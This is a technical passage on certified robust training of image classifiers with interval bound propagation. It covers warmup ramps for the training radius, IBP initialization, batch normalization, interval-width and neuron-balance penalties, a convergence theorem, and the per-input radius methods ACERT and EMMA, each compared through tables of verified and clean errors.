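The evidence that a ramp stabilises IBP training is strong. Training at a radius of 0.4 on MNIST failed without one, a ramp 2.5 times as fast failed on the small network, and short ramps failed on some of Zhang and colleagues' architectures. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that IBP training of a very wide two-layer ReLU network converges to zero robust training error, with high probability, if the radius is small enough. This gives some theoretical support for starting with a small radius, although the theorem does not cover a radius that grows during training.

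Once training converges, a longer ramp does not reliably make the network more accurate. At small radii on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues got lower verified errors from shorter ramps because the networks had less time to overfit. For a training radius of 0.4, they replaced the original 17-epoch ramp with one of 50 epochs and doubled the total training time. IBP's verified error rose by 1 to 2 percentage points. CROWN-IBP's fell from 12.84% to 12.06% at a test radius of 0.4 and stayed about the same at smaller radii. They also changed the batch size and learning rate, so the ramp may not be responsible for either result.

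What the network learns during the ramp affects its final accuracy. IBP and CROWN-IBP differ only while ε is rising. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they then minimise the same loss for more than a thousand epochs, yet CROWN-IBP still finishes 3 to 4 points ahead. Long training at the full radius therefore does not make up for IBP's poor start.

A short ramp can also give training a good start. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) changed the initial weights to keep the bounds from exploding, and also changed the normalisation and the loss during the ramp. It reached a verified error of 65.03% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 160 epochs, compared with 66.94% for CROWN-IBP in 3,200.

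## Why the ramp was long and how it was shortened

In 2020 Kaidi Xu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for 2,000 epochs with a faster version of CROWN-IBP. Shi and colleagues count 900 of these epochs as warmup. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) divides those 900 into 100 epochs of ordinary training and 800 of ramp. Gowal and colleagues had used a ramp twice as long.

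In 2021, Shi and colleagues described the long ramp as a slow way of finding good starting weights for training at the full radius. The usual starting weights suit ordinary training but make IBP's intervals very wide, and a long ramp gives training time to narrow them. They also found that IBP training switches off too many neurons, and that a short ramp makes this worse.

### How fast the intervals widen

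Under IBP, the width of a neuron's interval is the sum of its n input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. With random weights, the average width grows by a factor of n · E|W|, where E|W| is the average absolute weight.

ReLU then halves the average width. For example, an interval of width 1 centred at 0.2 runs from −0.3 to 0.7, and ReLU cuts it down to the part from 0 to 0.7. Because the random weights are symmetric about zero, an interval of the same width centred at −0.2 is equally likely, and ReLU leaves only 0 to 0.3 of that one. The two intervals had a total width of 2 and keep a total of 1, and the same is true of every such pair. From one layer to the next, the average width thus grows by a factor of

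(n/2) · E|W|

Shi and colleagues compare several standard initializations. The one they call Xavier, the default in their software, has an average absolute weight of 1/(2√n), which corresponds to weights spread evenly between −1/√n and 1/√n. The growth factor is then √n/4, or 45.25 in a layer with n = 32,768.

The table applies this formula to the seven-layer network that Shi and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, without batch normalization. At a radius of 8/255, each input interval is 0.063 wide. No ReLU comes before the first layer, so its factor is √n/2.

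| Layer | Inputs per neuron | Growth factor | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 27 | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| Convolution 2 | 576 | 6.0 | 0.98 |
| Convolution 3 | 576 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Convolution 4 | 1,152 | 8.5 | 50 |
| Convolution 5 | 1,152 | 8.5 | 420 |
| Fully connected | 32,768 | 45.25 | 19,000 |

The intervals become about 300,000 times as wide over the six layers. For the average width in the last row to fall to 1, ε would have to be about 0.0004/255, so a ramp that starts with these weights has to start very close to zero.

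Weights that keep a network's ordinary values at a steady size make its intervals explode. A neuron's output is a sum of n terms with random signs, which largely cancel, so its typical size grows only with √n times the size of the weights. Interval widths have no signs to cancel, so they grow with n times the size of the weights, and the problem is worst in layers with many inputs. Kaiming initialization, designed to keep ordinary values steady in ReLU networks, gives the intervals a growth factor of 102 in the largest layer when the weights are Gaussian. When Shi and colleagues tried it with plain IBP, verified error on CIFAR-10 rose from 67.01% to 68.07%.

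### Smaller starting weights

The first remedy is to choose weights for which the growth factor is exactly 1. Shi and colleagues draw them from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

σ = √(2π)/n

The average absolute value of such a weight is √(2/π) · σ = 2/n, so (n/2) · E|W| = 1 for every n. This is called IBP initialization. In the layer with 32,768 inputs, the standard deviation σ is 0.000076, about 40 times smaller than the default.

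Such small weights also shrink the typical size of a neuron's output, by a factor of about 14 in a layer with 576 inputs and about 100 in the largest layer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may harm the early part of the ramp, when training is still close to ordinary classification.

Smaller weights do not make the bound more accurate either. In the small example network, halving the hidden weights halves both the true effect of a perturbation on the margin and IBP's estimate of it, so their ratio stays at 0.8. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* proves that in networks without activation functions, this ratio does not depend on the scale of the weights. The ratio does depend on the architecture, and it falls exponentially as layers are added. For two random layers with 500 hidden neurons between them, it is 0.056, so IBP's intervals are on average 18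 times wider than necessary. IBP initialization can therefore make the start of training easier, but the network still has to learn weights for which IBP is accurate.

### Dead neurons

IBP training also favours neurons that never switch on. If the upper limit of a neuron's interval is below zero before the ReLU, the neuron outputs zero for every allowed input. Its output interval then has no width and does not loosen later bounds, whereas a neuron that is always on passes its interval along at full width. Training can therefore tighten the bound by switching neurons off.

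In the example network, the certified margin at ε = 0.15 is −0.175. A bias of −1.1 on the second hidden unit, h2, would keep h2 at zero for every allowed input and raise the certified margin to 0.1. But h2 is the only evidence for the other class, so if it were zero for all inputs, the network could never predict that class.

Shi and colleagues observed this imbalance in their CIFAR-10 networks, with a larger share of inactive neurons when the ramp was shorter. This is less of a problem with CROWN-IBP, because its linear bounds are exact both for neurons that are always on and for those that are always off. Even without the two penalties described below, about 19% of the neurons in a CROWN-IBP network were always on.

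### Batch normalization in every layer

Batch normalization shifts each neuron's values to a mean of zero over a batch of inputs and rescales them to a standard spread. In certified training, the mean and spread come from the unperturbed inputs, and the same shift and scale apply to both ends of each interval. Centring moves the intervals towards zero, so fewer lie entirely below zero.

Earlier certified networks normalized only some layers or none. Shi and colleagues normalize every layer and also test the two operations separately. The last row of the table is their full method, so the other remedies were apparently used in every row.

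| Batch normalization | Always on | Always off | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 90.6% | 57.36% | 69.91% |
| Centring only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 55.36% | 68.07% |
| Rescaling only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 54.41% | 67.78% |
| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 51.72% | 65.58% |

The errors fall as the share of active neurons rises, but that rise may not fully explain the improvement, because batch normalization also helps ordinary training. Three quarters of the neurons are still inactive in the best network.

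Batch normalization partly undoes IBP initialization. Small weights reduce the spread of the ordinary values, and batch normalization divides by that small spread, which widens the intervals again. Shi and colleagues found that in the last layer of fully normalized networks, the intervals in the first epoch were about 110 times wider with the default weights than with IBP initialization. A few epochs later, they were only about twice as wide.

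### Two regularizers that fade out

The last remedy consists of two penalties that apply only until ε reaches its full value. One limits the width of the intervals. For each hidden layer it equals

max(0, τ − input width / layer width)

where both widths are averages over the batch and τ is 0.5. This is a hinge loss, and a layer stops contributing once its intervals are at most twice as wide as those of the input. In the example network, the hidden intervals are 4ε wide and the input intervals 2ε, so the penalty is zero at every radius. Morawiecki and colleagues had penalised the squared widths themselves, which are tiny while ε is small. A penalty on the ratio can act from the start of the ramp.

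The slope of this penalty is small when the intervals are extremely wide. Halving the width of a layer's intervals lowers the penalty by 0.1 if they are 10 times as wide as the input's, but by only 0.001 if they are 1,000 times as wide. This may explain why Shi and colleagues found that the penalty falls faster when training begins from IBP initialization.

The other penalty balances neurons that are always on against those that are always off. For each layer, it adds up the centres of the intervals in each group and compares the two sums, ignoring their signs. Suppose 10 neurons are always on with an average centre of 1, and 80 are always off with an average centre of −0.5. The sums are 10 and 40, so their ratio is 0.25 and the penalty is max(0, 0.5 − 0.25) = 0.25. The penalty is zero when neither sum is more than twice the other, so the two groups don't need equal numbers of neurons. A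 similar term compares how much each group contributes to the variance within the layer.

Shi and colleagues average both penalties over the layers, divide them by τ and add them to the robust cross-entropy with the weight

λ = λ₀ · (1 − ε/target radius)

The initial weight λ₀ is 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on TinyImageNet. The weight falls to zero as ε reaches the target, and training then continues with the robust cross-entropy alone. On CIFAR-10, values of λ₀ from 0.1 to 1.0 gave mean verified errors between 65.42% and 66.54%, and 2.0 gave 66.91%.

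### The short schedule

The CIFAR-10 schedule has one epoch of ordinary training, 80 epochs of ramp and 79 epochs at the full radius. The radius grows exponentially during the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that. Shi and colleagues chose this shape to keep the radius small at first, when training is least stable.

They describe the curve in words and give no formula. The table is based on the assumption that the first quarter follows a fourth power and joins the straight part without a jump in value or slope. Other smooth curves would change the figures from epoch 41 on by less than half a pixel step.

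| After epoch | ε on this ramp | ε on a straight ramp | Weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.04/255 | 1/255 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 0.6/255 | 2/255 | 0.46 |
| 41 | 3.1/255 | 4/255 | 0.31 |
| 61 | 5.5/255 | 6/255 | 0.15 |
| 81 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 0 |

Ten epochs into the ramp, ε is about 25 times smaller than it would be on a linear ramp. The learning rate stays constant until epoch 120, well after the ramp has ended. On CIFAR-10, the training radius equals the test radius because making it 10% larger, as Gowal and colleagues did, brought little improvement here.

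### What each remedy contributes

Shi and colleagues tested combinations of the remedies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, running each combination five times. The 20-epoch ramp was part of a 70-epoch schedule, and the 80-epoch ramp was part of a 160-epoch schedule. The standard deviations are between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

| Remedies | Verified error, 20-epoch ramp | Verified error, 80-epoch ramp |
|---|---|---|
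| None | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| Batch normalization, convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% |
| Batch normalization, all layers | 69.88% | 67.01% |
| All layers, IBP initialization | 69.60% | 67.63% |
| All layers, IBP initialization, width penalty | 68.96% | 66.74% |
| All layers, IBP initialization, balance penalty | 69.38% | 66.46% |
| All layers, both penalties | 69.29% | 66.34% |
| Everything | 68.81% | 65.58% |

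With the 80-epoch ramp, batch normalization gives the largest single gain, 2.4 points. Nearly all of it comes from normalizing the fully connected hidden layer, where the intervals widen most.

IBP initialization makes no clear difference by itself. It lowers the verified error by 0.3 points with the short ramp and raises it by 0.6 with the longer one. When both penalties are present, it lowers the error by 0.5 and 0.8 points respectively. The penalties need batch normalization. Without it, the full set of other remedies gave a verified error of 69.91%, slightly worse than using no remedies. Shi and colleagues explain that an unnormalized network can satisfy the width penalty by making all its outputs small.

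The initialization and the penalties improve on batch normalization alone by 1.1 points with the 20-epoch ramp and by 1.4 points with the 80-epoch ramp. These figures don't show that the two changes replace a long ramp, because a substitute for it should help most when the ramp is short.

The first row also suggests that the old ramps were longer than necessary. Training without any of the remedies reached a verified error of 69.43% in 160 epochs. Zhang and colleagues had trained Gowal's large network with plain IBP for 3,200 epochs and got between 70.81% and 72.68%. The architectures differ, so the ramp may not explain the gap in error, but plain IBP clearly did not need a 1,600-epoch ramp to train at this radius.

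It is hard to tell from the CIFAR-10 results whether a longer ramp still helps, because the schedule with the longer ramp also has more than twice as many epochs. On TinyImageNet, Shi and colleagues kept the total at 80 epochs and compared ramps of 10 and 20 epochs. With all remedies in place, verified error differed between the two ramps by 0.01 to 0.26 points across three architectures, and two of the three did slightly better with the shorter ramp. Ten epochs were evidently enough there, but the target radius was only 1/255. The best length still varies with the dataset. Kaulen and colleagues found in 2026 that SABR, which applies IBP to a smaller box around an adversarial example, did better with longer ramps on CIFAR-10 and shorter ones on TinyImageNet.

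### Results

The next table compares verified errors with the best earlier results for networks of this general type. In the table, plain IBP uses batch normalization in every layer but none of the other remedies.

| Dataset and radius | Best earlier result | Plain IBP, short schedule | Full method, mean | Full method, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 12.06% in 200 epochs | 12.03% in 70 | 11.03% in 70 | 10.82% |
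| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.62% in 2,000 epochs | 67.01% in 160 | 65.58% in 160 | 65.03% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 84.14% in 800 epochs | 82.84% in 80 | 82.36% in 80 | – |

The often-quoted 65.03% is the best of five runs, and the mean is about half a point higher. On TinyImageNet, the improvement over the earlier record is 1.8 points, but plain IBP with full batch normalization already achieves 1.3 of those. Clean error there rose slightly, from 72.18% to 74.29%.

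The 160-epoch run took about 2.6 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 58 card-hours for the 2,000-epoch run of Xu and colleagues. The penalties account for less than a tenth of the shorter run's time.

CROWN-IBP can also do well on a short schedule. In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, its verified error after 160 epochs was 69.67%, but Shi and colleagues used a version that needs less computation and bounds the loss directly instead of the margin over each wrong class. The original version with full batch normalization reached 66.93% in 160 epochs, almost the same as its earlier result after 3,200 epochs. Adding IBP initialization or the penalties did not significantly change CROWN-IBP's results, which fits the explanation that these additions correct weaknesses of IBP's own bounds.

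### Training without a ramp

The explosion is still a problem in deeper networks. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer residual network on a schedule common in adversarial training, with no clean epochs, ramp or gradient clipping. They report that pure IBP training cannot be applied directly in this setting, partly because its loss explodes at initialization.

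They also tried two ways of mixing the IBP loss with an adversarial loss. MTL-IBP adds the two losses with weights α and 1 − α. Exp-IBP multiplies them instead:

(adversarial loss)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α

If the IBP loss is 10,000 and α is 0.1, it adds 1,000 to the sum in MTL-IBP but multiplies the adversarial part of Exp-IBP by only 2.5. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, De Palma and colleagues could not certify a meaningful share of images with IBP after MTL-IBP training, but certified almost 20% after Exp-IBP training. A loss that responds weakly to huge values can thus partly replace the ramp, though the Exp-IBP result is well below the 34% that Shi and colleagues certified with a ramp and a shallower network.

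### A convergence theorem

The theorem that Wang and colleagues proved in 2022 shows in a simple setting why IBP training needs a small radius at the start. Their network has two layers and m hidden neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ a_r · ReLU(w_r · x)

The network separates two classes by the sign of f(x). Its hidden weights w_r start as standard normal random numbers and are the only weights trained. Each output weight a_r is fixed at random to 1 or −1. The loss is the two-class cross-entropy of the IBP margin, and training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps with ε held constant.

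The theorem assumes that every coordinate of every training input lies between ε and 1, and that no input is shorter than some fixed positive length. It also assumes that allowed perturbations cannot make any two inputs point in the same direction from the origin.

Under these assumptions, training reaches zero robust error on the training set with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the network is wide enough and ε is small enough. IBP then certifies every training input. For N training inputs with d coordinates each, ε must be below a constant multiple of

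δ² λ₀² / (d^2.5 · N⁴)

and below a second limit of a similar kind. (The theorem as printed has N³, but the last step of the proof requires N⁴.) Here λ₀ is unrelated to the weight of the penalties above. It measures how much the gradients of the different training inputs differ at the start, and it is always positive under the second assumption.

In the proof, the loss falls exponentially as long as the hidden weights stay close to their starting values. They stay close for a time proportional to √m, so a wider network can train for longer. In ordinary training, the starting loss does not grow with m, so a wide enough network always has enough time. In IBP training, the bound on the starting loss contains a term proportional to ε · √m, because the intervals of all m hidden neurons add up in the output. This is the same √n growth that Shi and colleagues found with the default weights. If ε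 is too large, the starting loss is too high for the time available, and making the network wider does not help.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the twos and fives of MNIST with ε fixed throughout training. At ε = 0.04, even a network with 80,000 hidden neurons had a training error far from zero. At larger ε, the networks did no better than guessing.

The theorem is much too strict to predict which radii work in practice. For 10,000 images of 784 pixels, d^2.5 · N⁴ is about 2 × 10²³, so the permitted radius is far smaller than any that researchers use. Training at a larger radius will not necessarily fail. With a ramp, Shi and colleagues trained deeper networks on all ten digits at a radius of 0.4, ten times the radius at which problems appeared in the fixed-radius experiment.

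The theorem also doesn't describe successful IBP training, because its proof requires the weights to stay near their starting values, and successful IBP training changes them enough to make the bounds much tighter. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* measured the ratio of exact interval widths to IBP's in small CIFAR-10 networks trained for ε = 8/255. The ratio was 0.007 after adversarial training and 0.977 after IBP training. No theorem yet describes how the weights change to tighten the bounds while ε is rising, or how fast ε can rise without preventing that change.

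## A separate training radius for each input: ACERT and EMMA

During a ramp, every training image gets the same radius at a given step, although a network can certify some images much earlier than others. In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) instead train on each image at the radius the network can already certify for it. Their method, ACERT, uses interval bounds. EMMA, the loss behind the LipNeXt networks, applies a similar idea to Lipschitz networks, with a separate radius for each wrong class.

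Some attack-based methods already varied the radius from input to input. Nurlanov and colleagues point out that these methods choose the radius heuristically, for example by stopping an attack early, whereas a certified bound makes it possible to compute it.

### Training at the certified radius

ACERT's robust term is the cross-entropy on IBP's worst-case scores, as in the method of Gowal and colleagues. Only the radius differs:

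- If the network misclassifies the input, the radius is 0. The robust term is then the ordinary classification loss.
- If IBP certifies the input at a chosen maximum, the cap, the radius equals the cap.
- Otherwise, the radius is the value of ε at which the certified margin is exactly zero.

The input (0.6, 0.2) from the earlier example has a certified margin of 0.2 − 2.5ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.08, so ACERT trains it at that radius. The table adds two invented inputs whose margins fall at the same rate and compares ACERT with ordinary IBP training. ACERT's cap and IBP's shared radius are both 0.15, and the slopes are for two classes.

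| Clean margin | ACERT radius | Certified margin there | Slope | Certified margin at 0.15 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.55 | −0.575 | −0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.175 | −0.54 |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.625 | −0.35 | 0.625 | −0.35 |

The slopes are similar, but the radius also determines which weights the gradient changes. Training at the full radius too early mainly narrows the intervals, so IBP needs a ramp. ACERT trains each input only at the radius it has already reached.

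With two classes, the slope is −0.5 for every input whose radius is between zero and the cap, because the certified margin at that radius is always zero. ACERT therefore resembles MACER's hinge, which also has a constant slope until the radius reaches a threshold. Unlike the hinge's slope, ACERT's shrinks gradually beyond the cap and never becomes exactly zero. Misclassified inputs still get a gradient at least as large as those below the cap, but it improves only their clean margin.

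### Why a larger margin gives a larger radius

ACERT raises the certified margin at a fixed radius, although its aim is to enlarge the radius. Nurlanov and colleagues connect the two with the implicit function theorem. Let m(w, ε) be the certified margin as a function of a weight w and the radius, and let E(w) be the radius at which it is zero. Then

dE/dw = −(∂m/∂w) / (∂m/∂ε)

The margin falls as ε grows, so the denominator is negative. A change in w that raises the margin at the current radius therefore also raises the radius. (Nurlanov and colleagues define the margin with the opposite sign, so they minimise it.)

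In the example, the margin is (0.4 − 2ε) − w·(0.8 + 2ε), where w is the weight on h2. At w = 0.25 and ε = 0.08, the margin falls by 0.96 per unit of w and by 2.5 per unit of ε, so the radius falls by 0.384 per unit of w. Lowering w by 0.05 should enlarge the radius by about 0.019. The exact new radius is 0.1, an increase of 0.02.

The calculation must treat the radius as a constant when differentiating the loss. If the radius changed with the weights, the margin would stay at zero by definition, and its gradient would also be zero.

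ACERT gives more weight to inputs whose margins fall steeply with ε than it would if it directly maximized the average radius over a batch. Suppose one input's margin falls by 2.5 per unit of ε and another's falls by 5. Raising both margins by 0.05 increases the first radius by 0.02 and the second by 0.01, but each change lowers the loss by about the same amount.

### The cost of finding the radius

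A larger input box can only widen the intervals, so the certified margin never rises as ε grows. Nurlanov and colleagues prove that the margin is also continuous, so if it is positive at radius 0 and negative at the cap, it must equal zero somewhere in between. If it is zero over a range of radii, the smallest one is used.

They find the crossing with Brent's method, which fits simple curves through known points and falls back on halving the interval. In the example, the margin is 0.2 at radius 0 and −0.175 at radius 0.15, and a straight line through these two points crosses zero at the correct radius, 0.08, on the first try. In a deep network, the margin's slope changes where an interval's end reaches zero at a ReLU, so the search usually takes two to four iterations. Each iteration requires another pass of interval bounds, but the search can process a whole batch in parallel.

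The table shows how limiting the number of iterations affects results on CIFAR-10. Nurlanov and colleagues reimplemented the short-ramp method of Shi and colleagues as their baseline and call it FastIBP. The average certified radius is given as a percentage of the cap, 8.8/255. No run includes a separate clean loss.

| Training | Iterations | Clean accuracy | Average radius | Time per step | Total time |
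|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastIBP | – | 48.94% | 41.23% | 0.02 s | 6.1 h |
| ACERT-fast | 0 | 54.35% | 42.37% | 0.02 s | 6.1 h |
| ACERT | 2 | 61.82% | 41.66% | 0.07 s | 7.2 h |
| ACERT | up to 100 | 61.64% | 41.79% | 0.22 s | 10.0 h |

Two iterations are enough, since a more exact radius makes no clear difference. With two iterations, a training step takes about 3.3 times as long as FastIBP's, but the total time rises by less than a fifth, partly because it includes validation, where FastIBP also computes certified radii.

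### Skipping misclassified inputs in IBP training

ACERT-fast trains misclassified inputs at radius 0 and correctly classified ones at the cap, without searching for a radius. FastIBP trains all inputs at the cap, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of skipping misclassified inputs, which the experiments on MACER and the clipped hinge did not do.

Skipping misclassified inputs raised clean accuracy by 5.4 points and the average radius by 1.1 points, with no extra computation. The learning rate schedule may also have differed, because Nurlanov and colleagues found that a cyclic schedule helped ACERT but not FastIBP. They give no certified accuracy at a fixed radius for ACERT-fast, so the gain in average radius may come mostly at small radii.

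An earlier experiment supports giving misclassified inputs more attention. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) tested COLT, a method that trains a network layer by layer, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and reports that misclassified inputs strongly influence certified robustness. This finding is compatible with the ACERT-fast result because ACERT-fast still trains on every misclassified input and omits only the perturbation.

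ACERT with two iterations also gives correctly classified inputs their own radii. Compared with ACERT-fast, this raises clean accuracy by another 7.5 points, which is most of ACERT's total gain in clean accuracy, but lowers the average radius by 0.7. ACERT's gain in average radius therefore comes from the earlier step to ACERT-fast.

### Accuracy against robustness

For each method, Nurlanov and colleagues trace a curve of clean accuracy against average radius by varying κ, the weight of a separate clean loss. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, ACERT's average radius is 18% of the cap (about 1.6/255) and FastIBP's is 9% (about 0.8/255). At 38% clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, ACERT's is 14% and FastIBP's is 7%.

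The difference is much smaller where both networks are more robust. The last column gives certified accuracy at a fixed test radius of 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet.

| Dataset and cap | Method | κ | Clean accuracy | Average radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | FastIBP | 0 | 97.61% | 94.69% | 93.13% |
| | ACERT | 0 | 98.42% | 95.01% | 93.20% |
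| CIFAR-10, 8.8/255 | FastIBP | 0 | 48.94% | 41.23% | 34.97% |
| | FastIBP | 0.8 | 62.84% | 40.70% | 23.71% |
| | ACERT | 0 | 62.21% | 41.80% | 26.61% |
| | ACERT | 0.25 | 64.63% | 41.20% | 24.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | FastIBP | 0 | 25.08% | 21.06% | 17.29% |
| | FastIBP | 0.85 | 30.67% | 19.90% | 11.51% |
| | ACERT | 0 | 32.66% | 21.38% | 12.42% |

Without a clean loss, ACERT has 13 points more clean accuracy than FastIBP on CIFAR-10. But FastIBP with κ = 0.8 nearly matches ACERT's clean accuracy, and its average radius is only 1.1 points lower. At this point on the curve, tuning κ alone therefore gives most of the benefit of per-input radii, although ACERT's certified accuracy at 8/255 is still 2.9 points higher.

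FastIBP without a clean loss is the better choice for someone who needs a radius of 8/255 and can accept low clean accuracy. It certifies 8.4 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images than ACERT, although its average radius is slightly smaller. Nurlanov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and argue that research on certified training has focused too much on large radii.

Their summary score, ART, is the square root of the product of clean accuracy and average radius. Sun and colleagues showed that average radius can favour easy inputs at the expense of hard ones in randomized smoothing, and ART shares this weakness. The cap on the radius limits the problem here. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer on CIFAR-10 has 10% clean accuracy and an average radius of 10% of the cap, so its score is 10, far below ACERT's 51.

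Nurlanov and colleagues also compared ACERT with SABR's published CIFAR-10 network. The SABR network had the largest average radius in the comparison, 42.45%, with 52.38% clean accuracy. They measured every radius with IBP, which probably understates SABR's result because training on SABR's smaller boxes does less to tighten IBP's bounds.

### Removing the ramp

Nurlanov and colleagues raise ACERT's cap on the radius from zero to its full value over the first 80 of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. In principle, ACERT doesn't need this ramp. An untrained network certifies little, so most inputs should start with small radii that grow as the network improves. Nurlanov and colleagues also tested ACERT without the ramp. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then average radius.

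| Method | κ | With ramp | Without ramp | Drop in ART score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastIBP | 0 | 48.94% / 41.23% | 33.44% / 29.64% | 13.45 |
| FastIBP | 0.8 | 62.84% / 40.70% | 52.10% / 37.10% | 6.52 |
| ACERT | 0 | 62.21% / 41.80% | 52.65% / 38.95% | 5.64 |
| ACERT | 0.25 | 64.63% / 41.20% | 54.41% / 37.96% | 6.15 |

Removing the ramp made every method worse. ACERT without a clean loss had the smallest drop in score, 5.64, but still lost almost 10 points of clean accuracy, so per-input radii provide only part of the ramp's benefit. FastIBP with a heavy clean loss did nearly as well, with a drop of 6.52.

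Nurlanov and colleagues explain that some inputs can have large certified radii even early in training. Without a ramp on the cap, ACERT trains these inputs at large radii straight away, which can constrain the network too strongly before it has learned to classify. For instance, a barely trained network might predict "ship" for nearly every image. It would be correct on the ships, and their certificates could be large, because a prediction that hardly depends on the input is hard to change. A large certified radius at this stage is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned.

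None of the four networks collapsed to guessing, unlike those of Gowal and colleagues on MNIST at a radius of 0.4. One likely reason is that both methods use the starting weights and batch normalization of Shi and colleagues. But removing the ramp may also have removed the two penalties. Their weight in the original formula depends on how far ε is below its target, so if Nurlanov and colleagues kept that formula, the weight was zero from the start. The drops in the table would then overstate the importance of the ramp itself.

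*Tactics on Refining Decision Boundary for Improving Certification-based Robust Training* keeps the ramp but tunes the perturbation schedule automatically during training. It also gives training inputs different weights in the loss, whereas ACERT varies the radius for each input.

### EMMA: a radius for each wrong class

Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization) in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023). They use GloRo networks, which Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson introduced in 2021. GloRo training computes the network's Lipschitz constant at each step and includes it in the loss so that gradient descent can reduce it, rather than giving every layer a constant of 1.

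For each wrong class i, the gap between the true class's score and that of class i can change by at most K_i per unit of ℓ2 distance, where

K_i = ‖w_y − w_i‖ · K

Here w_y and w_i are the last-layer weights of the true class y and of class i, and K is the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer. Using a separate constant for each pair of classes gives a tighter certificate than dividing the margin by √2 times a constant for the whole network.

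The earlier GloRo loss raises each rival class's score by ε·K_i, the most it could gain on the leading class within the radius, and then penalises only the highest result. Hu and colleagues found that this becomes inefficient with many classes, because the strongest rival keeps changing. Training against a new rival can then undo progress against the previous one. In the first 100 epochs on TinyImageNet, the strongest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

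EMMA includes all rivals at once and gives each its own radius. With f_y and f_i for the scores, the distance that the network can currently certify against class i is

r_i = (f_y − f_i) / K_i

The training radius ε_i equals r_i, but is never less than 0 or more than ε. The loss is cross-entropy with raised rival scores:

−log [ exp(f_y) / (exp(f_y) + Σ exp(f_i + ε_i·K_i)) ]

where the sum runs over the wrong classes.

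Suppose the true class has a score of 1.0, every K_i is 2 and ε is 0.25. The table shows three rivals under EMMA and under the same loss with a fixed radius of ε. The share is the softmax probability of the raised score, which is also how strongly the gradient pushes that score down.

| Rival's score | r_i | ε_i | Raised score, EMMA | Share | Raised score, fixed radius | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
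| 1.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.4 | 0.32 |
| −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.06 | −0.5 | 0.05 |

The first rival scores higher than the true class, so EMMA leaves its score unchanged and training first has to correct the classification. The second scores lower, but the full increase would put it above the true class, so EMMA raises it only to an exact tie. The third remains well below the true class even after the full increase.

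EMMA's formula sets the radius to zero only against the classes that score higher than the true one, although Hu and colleagues write that the radius is zero when the network misclassifies an input. The misclassified input in the table therefore still has a robust term against the other two incorrect classes. EMMA leaves out less than ACERT, which trains such an input at radius zero against every class.

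The choice of radius mostly affects how hard the loss pushes down the Lipschitz constants. The gradient with respect to K_i is rival i's share times ε_i. Summed over the three rivals, the gradient is 0.03 under EMMA and 0.20 with the fixed radius, so the fixed radius makes that push more than six times as strong on this input.

As in ACERT, the radius must be held constant when the gradient is computed. When ε_i is between its limits, ε_i·K_i equals f_y − f_i, so the raised score f_i + ε_i·K_i equals f_y. Differentiating through ε_i would therefore remove class i from the loss. With ε_i held fixed, the gradient lowers f_i, raises f_y and reduces K_i.

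### EMMA's ramp and the comparison of losses

Hu and colleagues also keep a ramp, although they describe ε_i as adapting the strength of the robust term to the progress of training. The upper limit on ε_i starts at a tenth of the test radius and rises linearly to twice the test radius halfway through training. For a test radius of 36/255 and 800 epochs, the limit starts at 3.6/255, passes the test radius at about epoch 190 and stays at 72/255 from epoch 400. They report no run without the ramp. In the second half of training, an input reaches the limit only at twice the test radius, and even then its gradient fades gradually.

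They compared EMMA with GloRo TRADES, a variant of the earlier loss that balances clean accuracy and robustness. In the table, the LiResNet differs from the ConvNet only by adding each block's input to its output. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| Dataset | Network | GloRo TRADES | EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 71.7% / 58.8% | 72.5% / 59.2% |
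| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 79.6% / 66.2% | 80.4% / 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ConvNet | 53.4% / 34.0% | 50.6% / 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 57.8% / 37.3% | 54.2% / 37.8% |
| TinyImageNet | ConvNet | 42.2% / 26.6% | 40.0% / 27.4% |
| TinyImageNet | LiResNet | 45.8% / 28.8% | 43.6% / 30.0% |

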